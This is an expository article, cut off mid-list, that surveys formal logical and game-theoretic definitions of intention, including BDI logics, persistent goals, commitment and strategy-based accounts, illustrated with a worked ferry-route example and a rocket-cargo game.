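# Formal definitions of intending an outcome in games and sequential decisions

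## What is it to intend an outcome several steps ahead?

To intend an outcome is to have settled on bringing it about. A person can intend to catch a ferry this evening or to win a chess game twenty moves from now, though both outcomes also depend on later choices and usually some luck. Philosophers of action have long asked what this state of mind consists in. Since about 1990, logicians and computer scientists have also tried to define it formally, so that someone who knows an agent's options, beliefs and actions could work out which outcomes the agent intended and which merely came about. Their definitions differ a good deal, partly because they define different senses of the word "intention".

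### Wanting, predicting, being able, succeeding

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers broadly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) describes wanting both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. Having both desires is not irrational, but he would be open to criticism if he intended to do both.

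Intending also differs from predicting, although both can be expressed in the same grammatical form. "I am going to miss the ferry" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take the coast road" normally expresses an intention. Elizabeth Anscombe discusses this contrast at the start of *Intention* (1957) and refuses to base a philosophical account on our intuitive grasp of it. The computer scientist Singh, in the chapter *Intentions*, draws a distinction that is easier to work with. An agent may believe many things about the future and intend to prevent some of them. He may even believe that he will perform an action without being committed to it, meaning that he would not try again if a second attempt were needed.

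In Singh's model, an agent can intend an outcome without being able to ensure it. The agent picks out the courses of events he prefers, and he intends whatever eventually comes true on all of them. Singh gives an example in which a second agent has a move that prevents every preferred course, whatever the first agent does. The first agent still has his intention, but he lacks what Singh calls know-how.

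Intending an outcome does not guarantee success. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (the letters stand for belief, desire and intention), assume that an agent who intends an elementary action will attempt it, but that the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. People can also do what they intended without doing it intentionally, as when someone intends to skip breakfast and then forgets about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case from the literature on "causal deviance", in which a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but by making him nervous rather than by leading him to shake on purpose. A model that records only which action occurred and what resulted cannot represent this difference.

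### Three things called intention

The encyclopedia entry distinguishes intention for the future (I intend to finish this article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (I am typing with the further intention of writing an opening sentence) and intentional action (I am typing intentionally). Most theories try to explain what unites the three, but one can occur without another. I may intend to write a book review before I have opened the book or taken any other step towards writing it. I may drum my fingers intentionally with no further purpose. A man who is paid to pump water into a house, and keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned, arguably poisons the inhabitants intentionally even though he does not intend their deaths.

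Bratman's best-known example concerns the difference between intending something and doing it intentionally. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each tries to guide a missile into a target that is hard to hit. The player knows that the games are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. Hitting either one earns a reward, so it is sensible to try for each. Suppose he hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to. He has surely hit it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending to do it, which Bratman calls the Simple View, the player must have intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2. It would be irrational to have both intentions while knowing that they could not both succeed, but the player was not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intended something weaker, perhaps only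 to try for each target.

Hugh McCann objected that this view multiplies intention-like states. One can instead keep the Simple View and say that other considerations sometimes outweigh the demand for consistent intentions. The dispute bears on whether a formal definition may attribute to a rational agent two intentions that the agent knows to be incompatible.

Much of the logical literature is about intention for the future. Singh reserves the word "intention" for this kind because it connects with an agent's strategy and helps to predict behaviour. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, also study this kind, since they build intention out of goals that an agent keeps until she believes them achieved or impossible. A smaller group of papers examines the intention with which a player made a move in a game. This group includes *Checking Agent Intentions in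 Games* and *First Steps for Determining Agent Intention in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Chetcuti-Sperandio, Goudyme and colleagues, 2020). Both look, roughly, at whether the player chose the action most likely to bring about the outcome. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues switch freely between saying that a player "had the intention" to obtain something and that obtaining it "was intentional", but these are different claims if Bratman is right about the video games.

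### Intentions as plans

Most logicians who have tried to formalise future intention have worked from Bratman's account. On his view, humans are planning creatures who settle some matters in advance so that they can coordinate their later actions with their other activities and with other people. An intention is typically part of such a plan, and is a distinct state of mind that does not reduce to a desire plus a belief. One reason to think so is that we can settle on one of two equally attractive options, even when neither our desires nor our judgement of what is best favours either one.

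Once an agent has formed an intention, she stops deliberating about the question unless she has some new reason to reopen it. Because plans are usually partial, she then has to settle further questions. If she has decided to be on the evening ferry, for example, she has to work out how to get to the port. Her intention also rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman calls a set of intentions strongly consistent if the agent could combine them into one plan that could be carried out in full while her beliefs are true, and he holds that rational intentions meet this condition, other things being equal. He also demands means-end coherence, which requires that an agent who intends an end, and believes that she must intend a certain means to achieve it, intend that means. He defends both demands on pragmatic grounds, arguing that plans are largely for coordination and that plans that violate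 these demands coordinate badly.

This argument has a well-known difficulty. If the usefulness of planning gives me a reason to follow each particular plan, then a foolish decision can create a reason in its own favour. If it does not, I may have good reason to maintain a habit that, on this occasion, leads me to do something unreasonable. Bratman has since replied that the irrationality lies in a combination of attitudes, which the agent can repair either by dropping the end or by adopting the means, and that coherence over time has a value of its own as a form of self-government. Others, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think that there are no such special requirements, only the ordinary reasons for and against each action. The formal work has mostly proceeded without settling this dispute.

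### The asymmetry thesis

Bratman argues that an agent can reasonably intend to do something without believing that she will do it, but not while believing that she won't. This has become a standard check on formal theories. In his example, he intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home, but knows that once on his bicycle he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, and there is nothing wrong with his intending to stop. If he believed that he would not stop, his plan would be inconsistent with his beliefs.

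A rational agent can intend *p* without believing that *p* will come about, but not while believing that *p* will not come about. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, call this the asymmetry thesis and credit it to Bratman's 1987 book.

Putting the thesis into a logic makes it stricter. Bratman allows that a person could intend to stop at the bookstore and believe that he won't, though such a person is open to criticism. Singh writes that the combination should be inconsistent, which excludes it from the model, so the formal agent never makes this mistake.

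The rival view is that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Paul Grice defended it by pointing out that "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd, and Gilbert Harman defended it because it explains how intentions figure in practical reasoning. Bratman argues that the requirement cannot be weakened to a belief that success is more likely than not, because rational intentions should combine into one rational plan and beliefs of this kind do not combine. For example, if I give each of two independent undertakings a 0.6 chance of success, I give the pair a chance of 0.36, which is below one half.

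### Ann and the ferry

This section uses one invented example throughout. Ann wants to catch a ferry. Catching it is worth 10 to her, and missing it is worth 0. If she takes the motorway, she catches it with probability 0.6. The coast road always passes a lighthouse and then reaches a fork. From the fork, the harbour branch gets her to the ferry in time with probability 0.9, and the village branch never does. The motorway never passes the lighthouse, and Ann does not care about the lighthouse. She takes the coast road and then the harbour branch. All the probabilities are her own estimates, and they are correct.

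The simplest formal picture of Ann's problem is a decision tree, a diagram that branches from left to right. Ann chooses the branch at a decision node, and chance determines it at a chance node. Home is a decision node with two branches. The motorway leads to a chance node, with a 0.6 probability of catching the ferry and 0.4 of missing it, and the coast road leads to a second decision node, the fork. Logicians often redraw such trees to separate choice from chance. In Rao and Georgeff's version, each possible outcome of the chance events is a separate possible world, and the branches inside a world are Ann's options. In one world the motorway and the harbour branch are both clear, in another only the harbour branch is clear, and so on. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao, 2013) gives a general method for turning decision trees into possible worlds.

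A Markov decision process (MDP) is more convenient for longer problems. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that state *s*′ comes next if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. This probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters. Ann's problem needs six states: home, the fork, and four end states (caught by motorway, missed by motorway, caught by coast, missed by coast). If there were only two end states, "caught" and "missed", the final state would not show whether she had passed the lighthouse.

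The formal accounts treat a proposition as the set of states where it is true. "Ann has caught the ferry" is the set *F* = {caught by motorway, caught by coast}, and "Ann has passed the lighthouse" is the set *L* = {fork, caught by coast, missed by coast}. Both propositions are true only in the overlap of the two sets, {caught by coast}. The horizon is the number of steps after which the proposition should be true. Here it is two, and the motorway's end states continue through the second step.

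Some philosophers doubt that propositions are the right objects of intention. We intend *to* do things, and "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I do not mind who gets me there. Singh replies, in effect, that treating the objects of intention as propositions loses little, since his framework also represents the agent's strategy and can recover intended actions from it.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, fixes an action for every state where the agent has a choice, including states she will never reach if she follows it. Ann has four policies. The expected utility of a policy is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, so taking the coast road and then the harbour branch has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

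| Choice at home | Choice at the fork | Chance of *F* | Chance of *L* | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | Harbour branch | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Coast road | Village branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Motorway | Harbour branch | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| Motorway | Village branch | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |

The coast road is a good choice only if Ann then takes the harbour branch. If she thinks at home that she will take that branch with probability *q*, and the village branch otherwise, the coast road gives her a 0.9*q* chance, which beats the motorway's 0.6 only when *q* is above two thirds. Normally she can put *q* close to 1 because she has settled on the harbour branch. But if she were as absent-minded as Bratman's cyclist, she could intend to take it and still put *q* at 0.5. The coast road would then give her a 0.45 chance, so she would do better on the motorway.

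Ignorance is a different defect that gives the same figure. Suppose fog hides the signposts and the harbour is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The fork is now two states that Ann cannot tell apart, so her policy must prescribe the same turn in both. Either turn gives her 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Logicians represent such ignorance with a relation that links the states an agent cannot distinguish. They say the agent knows a proposition when it is true in every state linked to the actual one. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues apply this approach to Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

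In a variant of the example, Ann can also take a helicopter, which would get her to the ferry with chance 0.95 but would reduce her utility by 8 whether or not she caught the ferry. Its expected utility is 9.5 − 8 = 1.5. The helicopter gives her the best chance of catching the ferry, but by her own utilities it is a much worse choice than either the motorway or the coast road with the harbour branch.

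Suppose no helicopter was available, and Ann took the coast road and the harbour branch and caught the ferry. Compared with the motorway, her route raised her chance of catching the ferry from 0.6 to 0.9 and her chance of passing the lighthouse from 0 to 1. Someone who saw only her driving, and knew these chances but not her preferences, might well infer that she likes lighthouses. She also reached the fork, which she had to do to take the harbour branch. Which of these three outcomes did she intend? Would she still have intended to catch the ferry if a helicopter had been available and she had not taken it?

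## How do logics of belief, goals and commitment define intention?

Ann's decision tree records her options, her probabilities and how much she values the ferry, but not what she would have done if the coast road had been closed. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, include such facts in the definition of intention. They analyse intending an outcome as choosing it and being committed to it, and describe commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop her goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, state the definition in symbols and propose amendments to it.

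### From goal to persistent goal

In this theory a possible world is a line of events without branches. At any moment some lines are compatible with everything Ann believes, and she has chosen some of these. She believes whatever is true on all the compatible lines, and she has as a goal whatever is true on all the chosen ones. She chooses only among lines compatible with her beliefs, a condition Cohen and Levesque call realism, so she cannot have a goal that she believes she will never reach.

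Under realism, "goal" has a much wider meaning than usual. (Creel and colleagues call the attitude "choice" instead.) If Ann is sure that it will rain this evening, then it rains on all the lines compatible with her beliefs. The chosen lines are among these, so rain is one of her goals. The definition of intention therefore has to narrow the notion of a goal.

An *achievement goal* is something that Ann believes to be false now and that becomes true later on all her chosen lines. This excludes facts that she thinks hold already, such as that the earth is round, but it does not exclude the rain. A *persistent goal* adds commitment:

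P-GOAL(*p*) = GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬GOAL(LATER *p*))

Here LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will be true at some point, □¬*p* means that *p* is false now and always will be, and BEFORE(*A*, *B*) means that if *B* ever comes true, *A* comes true first. So Ann keeps *p* as a goal at least until she believes either that *p* is true or that it never will be. Someone who sets out to catch a ferry but gives up because of drizzle did not have a persistent goal of catching it.

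The BEFORE clause concerns what the agent will actually do, not what she now thinks she will do. Suppose two people leave home in exactly the same state of mind, and an hour later one of them gives up because of the drizzle. By this definition, only the other had a persistent goal when they left, even though their beliefs and choices were identical at the time.

Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent's goal to depend on background beliefs and on her other intentions. If Ann is taking the ferry only to see a friend on the island, she may drop the plan when she learns that the friend is away. Rao and Georgeff describe this as relativised commitment. They call an agent "fanatically" committed if she can give up a goal only when she believes that she has achieved it or cannot achieve it.

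### What intending adds to a persistent goal

To intend *p*, an agent needs a persistent goal with a more complicated content than *p* itself:

INTEND(*p*) = P-GOAL(∃*e* DONE([BEL(∃*e*′ HAPPENS(*e*′; *p*?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(*e*; *p*?))]?; *e*; *p*?))

The expression "*e*; *p*?" means that the agent carries out the action sequence *e* and that *p* is true afterwards. The part in square brackets describes her state of mind just before she starts *e*. Ann's persistent goal is thus to have done something that she started in that state of mind and after which she has caught the ferry.

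The words "there is some *e*" leave the means open, so the definition accommodates Bratman's partial plans. Ann can intend to catch the ferry before she has decided between the motorway and the coast road. The definition also makes her own agency part of what she intends. According to the last theorem of the 1990 paper, which Creel and colleagues restate, an agent who believes that someone else is going to achieve *p*, and that *p* can be achieved only once, cannot intend to achieve *p* herself. For example, if Ann is sure that the postman will deliver a letter, she cannot intend to deliver it.

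The belief clause requires that, just before starting, she believes she will do something after which *p* will be true. This excludes a driver who takes the coast road for the view, comes upon the harbour and boards the ferry on a whim, at least if the whole drive counts as the action.

The other condition in the brackets handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. On the way to the uncle's house, the intention agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The belief clause is satisfied, because he believed he was going to do something that would leave his uncle dead. But the definition also requires that the actions he actually performs, with their result, occur on at least one of his chosen lines. The accident occurs on none of them, so the uncle's death does not fulfil the nephew's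 intention.

This condition detects an accident only if the agent's actual course differs from every course he had chosen. The man who intended to shake as a signal, and shook because the intention made him nervous, still followed a course he had chosen. The definition must count his shaking as a success because it compares only sequences of events, not their causes.

Because of the same feature, the definition, taken literally, still seems to count Ann as intending rain that she merely expects. The test "*p*?" checks only that *p* is true once *e* is over, not that *e* made it true. If Ann is sure that it will rain this evening while she is driving, she believes that she will do something, namely drive a little further, after which it will be raining. Requiring that *p* be false when she starts would not help if the rain begins while she drives. The definition lacks a condition that *p*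 depends on what she does.

Chance causes a further difficulty. Ann believes that she will catch the ferry only if she catches it on every line compatible with her beliefs. But at the fork she gives the harbour branch a 0.9 chance, so if she takes the remaining 0.1 seriously, she misses the ferry on some of those lines. She therefore lacks the belief that the definition requires just before she acts, and catching the ferry does not count as fulfilling an intention to catch it. A more detailed model would reduce this problem, because by the time she walks up the gangway she may be certain of boarding. But Bratman's video-game player never reaches such a moment, because even the last move can miss.

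### Branching futures

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as an attitude as basic as belief and goals, instead of defining it from them. Their possible worlds are trees with a single past and a branching future, whose branches represent what the agent can still do. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch from the present, and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them.

Three sets of worlds describe the agent, and each world is a tree of possible futures. The belief-accessible worlds are those she thinks possible, the goal-accessible worlds contain the futures she wants, and the intention-accessible worlds contain the futures she has committed to pursuing. She intends whatever is true in all the intention-accessible worlds. A condition called strong realism requires every belief-accessible world to have a goal-accessible sub-world, and every goal-accessible world to have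 an intention-accessible sub-world. A sub-world is the same tree with some branches cut off and everything else unchanged.

In the world where both the motorway and the harbour branch are clear, the tree for Ann's beliefs has three routes: the motorway, the coast road with the harbour branch, and the coast road with the village branch. The tree for her goals might leave out the village branch. The tree for her intentions contains only the coast road followed by the harbour branch.

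Strong realism implies that if Ann has the goal of keeping some option open, she believes that she has that option. She need not believe that she will take it, because her beliefs are about the whole tree, not one path through it. Rao and Georgeff's asymmetry thesis follows, because if Ann intends to stop at a shop, she need only believe that some branch leads there.

The condition runs in one direction only, since a goal-accessible world need not be part of any belief-accessible world. Rao and Georgeff use this freedom to avoid the trouble with the rain. Ann can believe that rain is inevitable and still have a goal-accessible world in which it stays dry, and then rain is not one of her goals. This works formally, but the dry world is one that she does not believe possible, and it is not obvious what it represents in her mind. (Whether the same device deals with unwanted consequences of what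 she intends is a question for a later section.)

Whether Ann intends to catch the ferry or only to drive to the harbour depends on how the modeller represents chance. If each outcome of the chance events is a separate world, some worlds have a jam on the harbour branch, and no pruning of those worlds will produce a path that reaches the ferry that way. Since Ann intends only what is true in all the intention-accessible worlds, she intends to take the coast road and the harbour branch but does not intend to catch the ferry. However, Rao and Georgeff also label branches as successful or failed performances of an action. If success and failure are two branches of the same world, pruning can remove the failure, and Ann then intends to catch the ferry while believing only that she may catch it. The second representation is closer to the way people talk, but Rao and Georgeff's translation from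 decision trees uses the first.

### The politician and the poll

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper on deliberation uses that translation to explain where intentions come from. In its example, Phil, a member of the House of Representatives, can stand for the House again, which he is sure to win, stand for the Senate, or retire. He can conduct an opinion poll before deciding. The payoffs are 300 for winning a Senate seat, 200 for winning a House seat and 100 for standing for the Senate and losing. The poll has a 0.42 probability of showing a majority in favour of his switching to the Senate, and otherwise shows a majority against.

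Phil has four belief-accessible worlds, one for each combination of poll result (yes or no) and Senate race (win or lose). He knows that he could retire but does not seriously consider it, so retirement appears in the trees for his beliefs but not in those for his goals. To get from goals to intentions, he must evaluate the remaining plans by working backwards from the ends of the decision tree. Each decision node gets the value of its best branch. Each chance node gets the lowest value among its branches if Phil uses the maximin rule, or their probability-weighted average if he maximises expected value.

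Under maximin, standing for the Senate is worth 100 and standing for the House is worth 200, so Phil stands for the House. The poll doesn't lower his payoff and cannot change this choice, so both "no poll, House" and "poll, House" remain. He stands for the House on every remaining path, so he intends to do so, but he has no intention either way about the poll because the paths differ on it.

If he maximises expected value, the best plan is to conduct the poll, then stand for the Senate if the answer is yes and for the House if it is no. After a yes, standing for the Senate is worth 100 + 200*w*, where *w* is his chance of winning given that answer. This is more than the 200 he gets from standing for the House only if *w* is above one half. The whole plan is worth 0.42 × (100 + 200*w*) + 0.58 × 200 = 158 + 84*w*, which is between 200 and 242.

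To compare this plan with the others, suppose that Phil's chance of winning a Senate race is 0.7 after a yes and 0.3 after a no. (These two figures are invented for illustration.)

| Plan | Worst payoff | Expected payoff | Chance of a Senate seat | Chance of some seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand for the House | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand for the Senate without a poll | 100 | 193.6 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
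| Poll, then Senate if yes and House if no | 100 | 216.8 | 0.294 | 0.874 |

Phil adopts the plan with the highest expected payoff, which depends on all the outcomes and what each is worth to him. Simply standing for the Senate would give him his best chance of a Senate seat, and standing for the House would give him his best chance of having some seat. An observer who asked which single proposition his plan made most likely would therefore find neither of these. Ann likewise does not intend to take the helicopter, although it gives her the best chance of catching the ferry, because her intentions also depend on the total expected payoff.

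The decision rule also makes a large difference. Ann might miss the ferry on any route, so under maximin all her plans have the value 0 and none is pruned. She would then have no intention about which road to take, and even the village branch would remain among the futures she was prepared to pursue.

By Rao's theorem, if a deliberation procedure applied to a decision tree selects a sequence of actions *a* as a best plan, then in the possible-worlds model built from that tree, the agent intends that *a* be an option. The theorem refers to an option because several plans may tie for best, as they do for Phil under maximin. In the worlds where the poll goes against him, Phil does not stand for the Senate, so in all the worlds he intends the conditional that if he conducts a poll and the answer is yes, he will stand for the Senate.

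The theorem shows that an agent can deliberate with a decision tree, translate the result into the logic and reason there about what she now intends. The model defines the intention-accessible worlds as those that remain after deliberation, so the theorem is not independent evidence that people's intentions are their best plans. The model cannot represent someone who deliberates badly or who acts against her own judgement of what is best.

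Rao also explains where the decision tree might have come from. Phil may already intend to become rich and famous, and may have drawn up the tree while looking for ways to do so. If he had already intended to stand for the Senate, the tree would have had no House branches. The expected values determine what he intends only among the options that his earlier intentions allowed.

### When may an agent drop an intention?

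Deliberation explains how Ann comes to intend something, but not how long she should keep intending it. Rao and Georgeff answer this with separate axioms about how intentions change. They describe three kinds of agent:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until she believes that she has achieved it. Ann would go on trying to catch this evening's ferry after watching it leave.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives up when she no longer believes that success is an option.
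- An *open-minded* agent gives up when success is no longer among her goals, so Ann could turn back on hearing that her friend had left the island.

An agent can combine these policies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent who is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. She can change her aims but not reconsider her chosen means to them.

Together with the axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever, these axioms imply that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe she has achieved what she intends, because she can drop an intention only by coming to believe this. If her beliefs are always true, she will achieve it. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof does not use the axiom linking intending to acting, so the conclusion holds even if she never acts on her intention. They also prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent with true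 beliefs will achieve what she intends if she performs only intentional actions and, after each one, still believes what she had expected to believe. This result applies only if nothing unexpected makes her plan look infeasible along the way.

These accounts address when to keep an intention and when to give it up, but often an agent should keep the intention and change only part of the plan. Suppose Ann intends to drive to the ferry in the red car, and then promises that car to her brother. She should take the blue car instead, without changing the rest of her plan. The usual theories of belief revision do not give such fine control, so some later formalisms represent intentions as structures that the agent can modify a little at a time.

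In *A Logic of Intention and Attempt*, Emiliano Lorini and Andreas Herzig (2008) look more closely at the step from intending to acting. They distinguish an attempt from both the intention and the completed action. An agent who intends to do something now will attempt it, but the action takes place only if the conditions for it are met. If Ann turns the key but the battery is flat, she has attempted to drive off but failed. Their logic also covers how intentions persist and how an intention to reach an end leads to intentions about the means.

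### Objections to defining commitment as persistence

Singh, in *Intentions*, agrees that agents usually persist with their intentions and that this helps them anticipate one another and coordinate. But he treats persistence as a constraint on how agents update their intentions, not as part of what "intention" means. How long they should persist depends on how much they stand to gain or lose from the available actions, including what they lose by reconsidering, and he doubts that any purely qualitative rule could settle it.

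To illustrate his point, suppose the harbour branch has a toll that would lower Ann's utility by 20. Paying it gives her an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11, and going home gives her 0. She still believes that she can catch the ferry, so if her commitment is fanatical she pays. A defender of persistence can reply that Ann's commitment was relative to some background condition, such as there being no large toll. This gives the right answer here, but the defender has to specify which conditions count. If the condition is that catching the ferry is still the best thing to do, she will reconsider whenever the expected values change, and her commitment will add nothing to those values.

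Creel and colleagues take up three more specific objections that Singh raised in 1992. One concerns a theorem linking persistent goals to outcomes, and it resembles the difficulty with blind commitment. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal of something very unlikely, is always right when she believes that it has come about, and never comes to believe it impossible before dropping the goal. Given the original assumption that no one persists forever, it will come about even if she does nothing. Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents do not put things off indefinitely. Under this assumption, if an agent's persistent goal ends in any way other than her coming to think it impossible, she must at some point have had a definite plan that she believed she was carrying out. This links persistent goals to action only by assuming the link, and it rules out agents who get what they wanted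 while still putting off acting, who are surely common.

Another objection is that the original theory doesn't let an agent intend to repeat an action straight away. In that theory, an agent intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having just done it, after believing that she was about to do it. She can have a persistent goal only if she believes that its content is not yet true. If Ann has just rung a bell, she believes that she has just rung it, so she cannot intend to ring it again straight away. Under the amended definition, an agent intends an action together with some result that she wants from it. For example, a woodcutter wants each stroke to deepen the cut, and someone who rings an alarm a second time wants to warn whoever is within earshot now.

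Creel and colleagues conclude that agents should intend actions for their effects and not for their own sake. That is a reasonable rule for planning, but it does not fit people who drum their fingers with no further purpose. The rule would fit them if another tap counted as the result they intend, but then requiring a result would hardly restrict what an agent can intend.

The remaining objection is that the original definition makes it hard to pursue two intentions at once. Suppose Ann also intends to post a letter on the way, and will stop wherever she sees a postbox. She does not know in advance the exact sequence of actions that will get her to the ferry, so she cannot fulfil an intention to perform that sequence, even if she posts the letter and catches the ferry. Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing weak from strong intention. An agent weakly intends *p* if she has a persistent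 goal of having done something after which *p* is true. She strongly intends *p* if there is also a particular course of action that she believes she is now carrying out and believes will result in *p*. Ann can have several weak intentions and fit their steps together as she goes.

But the weak sense no longer has the clauses that excluded Chisholm's accident. Creel and colleagues accept that the nephew who runs over his uncle has fulfilled his weak intention to kill him, and they rely on the strong sense to distinguish what he did from a deliberate killing. The strong sense requires certainty, because an agent who strongly intends something allows for no future in which it fails to happen. Ann has a 0.9 chance of success at the fork, so she does not strongly intend to catch the ferry. Her intention is weak, like the nephew's, and the theory cannot use probability to distinguish the two cases,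 even though he would have given only a tiny chance to hitting his uncle by accident.

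## How is intention defined when other agents also choose?

Whether Ann caught her ferry depended on her own choices and on chance. If other people are choosing too, her best choice may depend on what they will do, which may depend on what they think she intends. Game theorists and logicians have adapted the definition of intention to such cases in several ways, and they disagree about whether Ann can intend an outcome she cannot bring about alone.

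### Strategies and the power to win

If Ann's goal depends on other people's moves, she usually cannot plan a fixed list of actions, because she does not yet know what she will be responding to. Rodenhäuser illustrates this with a number game in *Intentions in Interaction*. A referee gives Ian and Jane two consecutive whole numbers, 0 or higher, and each sees only his or her own. They take turns announcing whether they know both numbers, and drop out once they say they do. Suppose Ian has 2 and Jane has 3. Ian says he doesn't know, and then Jane says the same. If Jane had 1, she would have learned from Ian's first answer that he did not have 0, so she would have known he had 2. Ian therefore now knows that she has 3, and says he knows. Jane can then work out that he has 2, because with 4 he could not have known yet.

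Neither player could have predicted how many turns this would take, but each can intend a strategy, such as "say that you don't know until you do, then say that you know and stop".

A *winning strategy* reaches the goal whatever the other players do. Having one is neither necessary nor sufficient for intending to win. A chess player with a forced mate in two moves may not notice it, or may have decided to let her young opponent win. A player in a lost position can still intend to win and set traps in the hope of a blunder, because intention does not require what Singh called know-how. A logic that describes only what players are able to achieve is therefore not enough to define intention.

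### The rocket

*Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) starts from alternating-time temporal logic, a logic of ability. Its basic formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩φ means that the group *A* has a combination of strategies that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does.

Their example is a rocket that flies between London and Paris and can carry one piece of cargo. Agent 1 can load the cargo, unload it or fly the rocket. Agent 2 can unload or fly, and agent 3 can load or refuel. Any agent can also do nothing. The rocket needs refuelling after each flight. If some agents try to load while others try to unload, the majority wins, and a tie leaves the cargo where it is. At the start, the rocket and cargo are in London and the tank is empty.

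Agent 1 cannot deliver the cargo to Paris alone, because he cannot refuel. Agents 1 and 3 can do it together, even if agent 2 tries to stop them. First they both load, which outvotes agent 2. Then agent 3 refuels while agent 1 keeps voting to load, so that agent 2 can only tie. Agent 1 then flies to Paris and unloads. But being able to do this does not mean that they intend to.

Jamroga and colleagues therefore mark the actions that each agent may intend to take in each state, and assume that agents do only what they intend. They add an operator, (str*ₐ* σ)φ, which means "suppose agent *a* intends to follow strategy σ; then φ holds". They evaluate it by replacing *a*'s marks with the actions that σ prescribes and checking φ in the revised model. For example, if agent 3 intends always to do nothing, the tank stays empty on every possible course of events.

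The operator changes the marks but deletes no actions. If we suppose a second strategy for an agent, it cancels the first, and the agent can still do what he does not intend. The logic can therefore express that agents 2 and 3, by always doing nothing, keep the rocket in London forever while always remaining able to send it to Paris. This statement can never be true in some earlier logics, which represented commitment by removing the unintended actions from the model.

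So far the agents intend only actions. Jamroga and colleagues define the intention to bring about an outcome, which they call a goal, in terms of these:

GOAL*_A_*(φ) = (str_others any) ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩φ ∧ ¬(str_everyone any) ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩φ

Here "any" is the strategy that allows every available action, and ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every course of events that fits the agents' intentions. The group *A* has the goal φ if its intended strategy guarantees φ whatever the others do, and φ is not bound to come about whatever anyone does. Under the second condition, rain that will fall whatever anyone does is not a goal, which avoids the problem that expected rain caused for Cohen and Levesque.

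The first condition is more doubtful. If agent 3 does nothing out of laziness, the rocket never leaves London, so under the definition his goal is to keep it there. Jamroga and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with such unwelcome but inevitable consequences.

The definition also leaves out goals that an agent cannot guarantee, because in effect a group has a goal only if it has a winning strategy and intends to follow it. Suppose agent 1 intends to load the cargo, fly it to Paris as soon as there is fuel, and unload it there. The only evident point of this strategy is to deliver the cargo. But agent 3 might never refuel, so by the definition agent 1 does not have that goal, and the chess player in the lost position does not have the goal of winning.

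### Rational intentions and equilibrium

The operator can be applied to any strategy, rational or not. To define which ones are rational, Jamroga and colleagues use Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only his own. They express it with the same operator. Suppose everyone except player *a* follows the combination. If *a* could then guarantee himself a payoff of at least *v* by some strategy, his strategy in the combination must guarantee it too. The combination is an equilibrium if this holds for every player and every *v*. An intention is rational if it belongs to at least one equilibrium.

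Since the rocket game never ends, there is no final payoff to compare. A player might care about reaching a payoff at some point or about keeping it at every point, and each goal gives a different notion of equilibrium. For games that do end, Jamroga and colleagues prove that the "at some point" version is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In their version of the rocket game, agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 when the cargo has been unloaded in Paris. Agent 2 gets 1 while the cargo is in London and −3 while it is in Paris. Agent 3 likes a full tank and dislikes having cargo on board. Suppose agent 1 follows his delivery strategy, agent 2 does nothing, and agent 3 refuels whenever the tank is empty. From the starting state, these strategies form an equilibrium in the "at some point" sense. Agent 2 counts as satisfied because he starts with his best payoff, although he gets −3 once the cargo reaches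 Paris. The strategies are not an equilibrium in the "at every point" sense, because agent 2 could keep the cargo in London by voting to unload at every step, which would tie with agent 1's vote each time.

Whether doing nothing is a rational intention for agent 2 here depends on how one assesses payoffs over time. The equilibrium condition specifies only which intentions would be compatible with those of the other agents, not what agent 2 actually intends.

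### Plans and outcomes in Roy's account

Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, represents intentions about actions and intentions about outcomes separately, and then asks how they should fit together. He begins with a single agent and a decision tree. The agent's outcome-intentions are sets of outcomes. If Ann intends to catch the ferry, for instance, one of these sets contains all the outcomes in which she catches it. Her action-intentions are plans, which may leave some choices open. Roy imposes these conditions:

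- The agent does not intend the impossible, which formally is the empty set of outcomes.
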